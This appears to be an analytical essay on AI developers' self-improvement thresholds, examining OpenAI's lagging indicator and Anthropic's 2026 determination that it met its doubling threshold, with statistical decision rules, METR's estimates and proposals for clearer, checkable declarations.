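The lagging indicator for OpenAI's Critical level of self-improvement requires a fivefold speed-up over 2024 that the company can sustain for several months. In OpenAI's example, each generation takes four weeks, so six months would contain six and a half generations.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a blog post from May 2026, argues that this would come far too late, after about three years' worth of progress. The post assumes that "several months" means six and that the pace jumps straight from normal to five times normal. But six months at that pace is only 30 months of progress, and reaching three years would take a little over seven months.

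Assuming a sudden jump is generous, though. If the pace instead rose steadily from normal to five times normal over six months, those six months would add another 18 months of progress.

| Time at the fivefold pace | Progress after a sudden jump | Progress after a steady six-month rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 33 months |
| 4 months | 20 months | 38 months |
| 6 months | 30 months | 48 months |

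The post's estimate is therefore slightly high on its own assumptions but reasonable overall. Some of this progress would have happened anyway, including 6 of the 30 months if there is a sudden jump. Even so, a developer could be working with systems two years ahead of schedule before this indicator required it to halt.

The best argument for waiting is that a halt has very large downsides and a single fast generation is weak evidence. A new data centre, an unusual training idea or a change in the release schedule could make one generation fast. If such causes affected 10% of generations independently, they would produce three fast generations in a row only 0.1% of the time. But they may not be independent, since the same data centre could speed up all three.

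OpenAI can also point out that it has other protections besides the lagging indicator. Under the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent would reach the Critical level immediately. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination, and wants extreme caution with models it forecasts will reach Critical. According to the post, however, the leading indicator is also late, because a model has to surpass the best human researchers first.

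The complaint about undefined terms is harder to answer. OpenAI doesn't specify how to measure a generational improvement, how to compare one release with another, or how long "several months" is. The difference between three and six months is 15 months' worth of progress at the fivefold pace. The post also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that had no outside evaluator, so OpenAI would settle these questions alone.

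Even with clear definitions, the pace would be hard to measure. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With the same relative uncertainty, an estimate of 5 would have an interval of about 4 to 7, which is enough to show a large speed-up but not a fivefold one. METR's estimate also took a year of data rather than a few months.

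The post proposes halting when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon has reached two months. This threshold is more specific, but current tests can't settle whether a model has reached it either, because two months is about 350 working hours, well inside METR's interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A cumulative sum would keep the benefit of requiring persistence and reduce the delay. Each month, the developer could add the pace of progress, as a multiple of the 2024 pace, to a running total and subtract 1.5 so that small fluctuations don't build up. If it acted when the total reached 6, a fivefold pace would trigger the response in under two months, a threefold pace in four months and a double pace in a year. Under OpenAI's current wording, a double or threefold pace wouldn't trigger the response however long it lasted.

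### Permanent or revisable

The case for making a declaration permanent is strongest for a single, unchanged model, because its abilities don't shrink after release and people usually find ways to get more out of it. Permanence also removes the temptation to keep retesting the model until it happens to score low.

If a declaration can never be withdrawn, each new version tested adds another chance of a permanent false alarm. With a pass mark of 12 solved tasks, a developer whose versions all have a true success rate of 50% would have a 69% chance of declaring the level reached within four releases and a 90% chance within eight. Raising the pass mark to 17 would make false alarms rarer, but each test would then miss a system with a true success rate of 70% about 89% of the time.

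Making declarations permanent also makes early ones harder to justify, because the developer can't reverse a mistake. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm that lasts six months. The developer should then declare if the probability that the system has reached the level is above 9%. If the precautions had to stay for two years, a false alarm would be four times as bad, and the cut-off would rise to 29%.

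Whether a declaration should bind later versions also depends on the type of level it describes. The ability to replace a research staff is a property of a particular model, but a company's pace of progress can slow down again. Anthropic's 2026 declaration concerned the company's overall progress, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. A declaration about overall progress needs a way to expire, because no single model's test score could confirm or refute it.

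Developers can also keep a declaration and change the precautions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. Better safeguards would then be a reason to relax a limit, without anyone having to claim that the system had lost an ability.

A reasonable default is for later versions to inherit a declaration unless the developer shows that they are below the level. To withdraw it, the developer could have to run a fresh test of 200 tasks chosen by an outside evaluator and show that the upper confidence bound is below 60%. A version at 50% would pass this test about 89% of the time, and one at exactly 60% would pass less than 5% of the time. The developer should count every attempt, because a version at 60% that took the test ten times would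 have roughly a 40% chance of passing at least once.

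## Anthropic's doubling threshold in 2026, judged by each rule

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Less than three months later, it determined that it had met the doubling threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is an acceleration factor of 2, where the acceleration factor is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier baseline period. The main published estimates were all between 1.5 and about 2, so the verdict depends on the decision rule.

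### From August to November

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering February to July. The company wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes a related claim in the report, that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The first claim compares the current pace with the past, while the second compares it with what the pace would be now if nobody used AI. The policy requires a doubling on both comparisons.

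METR had access to the private version of the report. According to Zinner, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, just short of doubling. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

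The next published estimates were lower. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The company gave a figure of 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Progress had not necessarily slowed, since "at least 1.5" is only a minimum, and METR later got a figure above 1.7 by adding newer, unreleased models.

METR's staff worked on their own assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. They estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. According to Infobae's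 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

Zinner also compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company and its risks to investors in its share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

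On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also didn't seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff. The next day, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it had not relied on observations of current models, and it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

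When Zinner wrote two days later, he had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The declaration, which is supposed to trigger safety precautions, had appeared in a document about the risks of buying shares. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the underlying data and working out the implications.

### How the 1.9 comes about

The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which Todd thinks probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks. The acceleration factor is the ratio of two slopes on this index. Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* gives the example of an index that rises by 15 points a year and then by 30, for a factor of 2.

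In its simplest form, the calculation fits two straight lines that meet at a break date T:

- before the break: index = a + b × t
- after the break: index = a + b × T + k × b × (t − T)

Here t is time, a is the starting score, b is the baseline rate in points per year, and k is the acceleration factor.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and uses a recent trend of 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the baseline, the baseline is about 15.3 points a year, and a doubling would require 30.5. The estimate therefore falls short by about 1.5 points over a whole year. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay suspects that each pair consists of two versions of the same underlying model. Their scores differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is more than the shortfall.

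METR puts the break in the trend in October 2025. An analyst who picks the date of the sharpest bend after looking at the graph will find some acceleration even in random noise. Anthropic also has only about a year of data after this break, so one unusually good model near the end can steepen the whole line.

Anthropic hasn't released its best recent models. The Indian Express reports that METR knew three of them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a one-off jump with the Mythos models and no other change of pace.

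dprkay expected something in between, with a substantial jump at Mythos and a moderate acceleration afterwards. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but it is harder to tell a jump with some acceleration from a larger acceleration with no jump.

Analysts also have to date every model the same way. Suppose Anthropic finished training two models a year apart and the newer one scored 29 points higher. If someone dated the newer model by the end of its training but the older one by its release two months after training, the time between them would shrink to ten months. The rate would then appear to be 35 points a year instead of 29, and a factor of 1.9 would become almost 2.3.

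Epoch AI tested how such choices affect the industry-wide data. It repeated its analysis using only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases, the best score available each day, and a smoothed version of that daily record, which keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Its main conclusions were the same in all four cases. This supports the wider trend but doesn't settle the much smaller difference between 1.9 and 2.

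METR chose March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline for its overall judgement. It warns that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better than it should. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. But METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further recently, and that the index had sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact.

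### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model in October reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts about Anthropic's staff survey in its May review.

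Greenblatt's rule, with its exponent of 0.55, shows how far the polls are from the other evidence. If staff really worked 12 times as fast, research would be 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast as without AI. A doubling would require staff to work only about 3.5 times as fast, so they could be overestimating their speed more than threefold and AI would still have doubled the pace of research.

But the same conversion gives a factor of 2.7 for the earlier poll about Mythos 5, and 2.1 for the April figure for Mythos Preview. Anyone who trusted these answers would have declared the threshold met in the spring, when no other evidence showed a doubling. If staff report large gains both before and after a doubling, their answers do little to show whether it has happened.

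METR also interviewed about 15 key staff members. It concluded that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, which is a much weaker claim than saying they showed a doubling. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people rather than working on its own, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

### The verdict under each rule

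METR's 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so the one-sided 95% bounds are slightly closer to the estimate, at roughly 1.6 and 2.6.

| Rule | What it compares with the line of 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 1.9 | Not reached |
| Lower-bound | about 1.6 | Not demonstrated |
| Upper-bound | about 2.6 | Counts as reached, because it isn't ruled out |
| Expected-cost | a probability of about 37% that the factor is above 2 | Declare if a miss is more than 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm |
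| Informed judgement | all the evidence, including what METR couldn't publish | "Around twice", with disagreement |

The 37% comes from a rough reading of the interval. Ratios such as this are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling and a halving are equally large changes. If the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is

ln(2.8 / 1.5) / 3.92 ≈ 0.159

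because a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide. The line is ln(2 / 1.9), or 0.051, above the estimate, which is about a third of a standard deviation. About 37% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The odds against a doubling are then 0.63 to 0.37, and dividing one by the other gives the cost ratio of 1.7.

This treats the confidence interval as a probability distribution, which assumes that all factors seemed about equally likely beforehand on the logarithmic scale. Even on that scale, 1.9 is closer to the interval's lower end, and allowing for this raises the probability to 40%. Centring the curve on the middle of the interval, at about 2.05, raises it to 56%. Someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm would declare the threshold reached in all three cases.

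The next table applies the same calculation to the other estimates, assuming that each is as uncertain as METR's.

| Estimate | Factor | Probability of a doubling | Declare if the cost ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| dprkay's slope after a jump | 1.63 | 10% | 9 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 15% | 5.5 |
| METR's fit to the index | 1.9 | 37% | 1.7 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 | 46% | 1.2 |
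| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 50% | 1 |

With a cost ratio of 10, a developer would declare the threshold reached on every row, though only narrowly on dprkay's. It would also have declared this in August, 88 days before Anthropic told investors of its determination. If capability doubles every four months, it would have grown about 1.65-fold in those 88 days.

A cost ratio above 2 seems reasonable here. Most of the precautions that Anthropic plans at this threshold would be useful even if the factor were only 1.7. A false alarm would cost the company some money and might weaken some investors' confidence. If the policy required a halt to development instead, the cost ratio might be close to 1, and a probability between 37% and 56% would not clearly favor either decision.

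With this much uncertainty, the estimate would have to rise to about 2.4 to trigger a declaration under the lower-bound rule, or fall to about 1.4 to clear the company under the upper-bound rule. All of the estimates in the table are between those figures, so using 1.7 rather than 1.97 would not change the verdict under either rule.

METR would need roughly 40 times as many models over the same period to rule out a factor of 2 if the estimate stayed at 1.9, because the upper margin would have to be about six times narrower. Waiting would be more efficient, because a trend line becomes more reliable as its points spread out over time. If models kept appearing at the same rate, a second year of data would cut the error in the recent slope to about a third of its current size. But that result would come only after Anthropic had worked for another year at nearly twice its old pace.

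The estimates also aren't independent of one another. Those based on the index share most of their models and benchmarks, so a flaw in the index would affect them all. METR's overall judgement draws on wider evidence, including records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and computing power. That is a good reason to give it more weight than the index alone, although it is the estimate that outsiders are least able to check.

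People who relied on judgement didn't all agree. Scripps News notes some disagreement within METR's team, although the group believed that the rate of improvement had doubled. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought from reading the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate of "around twice" doesn't settle whether Anthropic crossed it, because that also depends on what Anthropic's policy means by a doubling.

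### Which progress, compared with what

METR's factor of 1.9 compares the present rate of progress with the past rate. Anthropic's policy compares the present rate with what it would be now without AI, which gives a different factor if progress would have sped up somewhat anyway.

If METR is right that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, other causes account for 0.18 of the 0.9 increase over the baseline pace. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.18 times the baseline, so AI multiplies it by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. The overall acceleration would have to be about 2.7 to meet this part of the definition, since 2.67 / (1 + 0.2 × 1.67) = 2.

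On the rough reading of the index, the probability of an acceleration that large is about 2%, compared with 37% for a simple doubling. Even if METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is an 80% interval centred on 2, the probability is about 19%. Under the expected-cost rule, a 19% probability would justify a declaration only if a miss were more than four times as bad as a false alarm. One phrase in the definition can therefore matter more than the difference between the estimates of 1.7 and 1.97.

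The policy's other baseline is the fastest past rate over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and it could also be higher than METR's. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, and Anthropic had reached a similar view in August. If those causes alone had kept progress at 1.5 times the old rate for three generations, that rate would become the baseline. The factor would then fall to about 1.3, and Anthropic would have to reach three times the old rate to meet the threshold.

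nostalgebraist makes a stronger version of this argument. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but had a similar one in late 2025. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the recent acceleration shouldn't be the same improvement in training reaching Anthropic later. Nobody explained OpenAI's speed-up by AI agents doing research, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough.

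METR would have to reply with evidence that AI is now doing much of the work. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* summarises part of METR's reasoning, which is that more computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. nostalgebraist's comparison weakens the point about duration, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted after 2024. The comparison doesn't address METR's other evidence, much of which is secret.

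Under the policy, automation need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's estimate of 80% meets that standard even if the true share is half as large, so a critic would have to show that a large role for AI was implausible, not just uncertain. The baseline is harder to settle because it depends on the same uncertain causes, and a small change in AI's share can move the factor well below 2.

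The policy also leaves unclear whose progress counts, since "AI aggregate capabilities" could mean those of Anthropic's models or of the best models from any company. Epoch AI found that the industry's best score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, but nostalgebraist points out that this has not happened again. On public data, the recent factor would be close to 1 if measured against the whole industry's pace after 2024. Anthropic evidently judged its own pace, since its prospectus refers to "our overall rate of progress".

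It's also unclear how to treat a jump. Anthropic could count a year as a doubling if a jump at Mythos and a moderately steeper slope together produced two years of baseline progress in that year, even though dprkay's slope is only 1.63 times the old one. But a single jump gives little reason to expect still greater acceleration, which the policy also requires.

### A threshold met by expectation

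Anthropic avoided some of these questions by relying on what it expected rather than what it had observed. If the acceleration factor is 1.9 now and the pace rises by another 10%, the central estimate becomes 2.1. With the same uncertainty, the probability of a doubling rises from 37% to about 61%. A developer can therefore reasonably say that it hasn't clearly observed a doubling but expects one.

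Zinner defends using expectations because most of the evidence arrives late. By the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this view, which had changed several times during the assessment.

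But Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without a number and a date, nobody can later show that the forecast was wrong. The policy also doesn't specify how likely a doubling must be before the company "expects" it. If 50% is enough, a modest upward trend from 1.9 would meet the requirement. The central forecast would have to be about 2.6, with the same uncertainty, if Anthropic has to be 95% sure.

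This makes it hard to tell which rule Anthropic followed. Its determination fits either a best-estimate rule applied to a forecast or an expected-cost rule under which a fairly likely doubling was enough. It doesn't seem to fit the lower-bound rule, unless the unpublished forecasts were far above METR's estimate. Anthropic also didn't consistently follow the upper-bound rule, which would have required it to treat the threshold as met in August unless its private evidence had ruled out a factor of 2.

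### Why outsiders can't settle it

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models, among other things. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons. He promised a report analyzing the company's pace and its position under the policy "in the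 coming weeks".

The argument about a roadmap is serious. If a particular way of using AI agents has greatly sped up Anthropic's research, a detailed description could help less careful companies do the same. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if Anthropic would not have released the report without them. He supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that lawmakers could see the full evidence without making it public.

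Even with full access to the report, researchers at METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't easily tell whether another team with the same access would have attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI or only 30%. If AI's share were 30%, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as expected without AI.

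Anthropic could make its decision much easier to check without revealing how it trains models. It could publish the baseline period it used, its central forecast with an interval and a date, the share it attributes to AI, and the probability at which it would declare the threshold met. Knowing that Anthropic sees, for example, a 70% chance of a doubling by next summer would hardly help other companies build better models.
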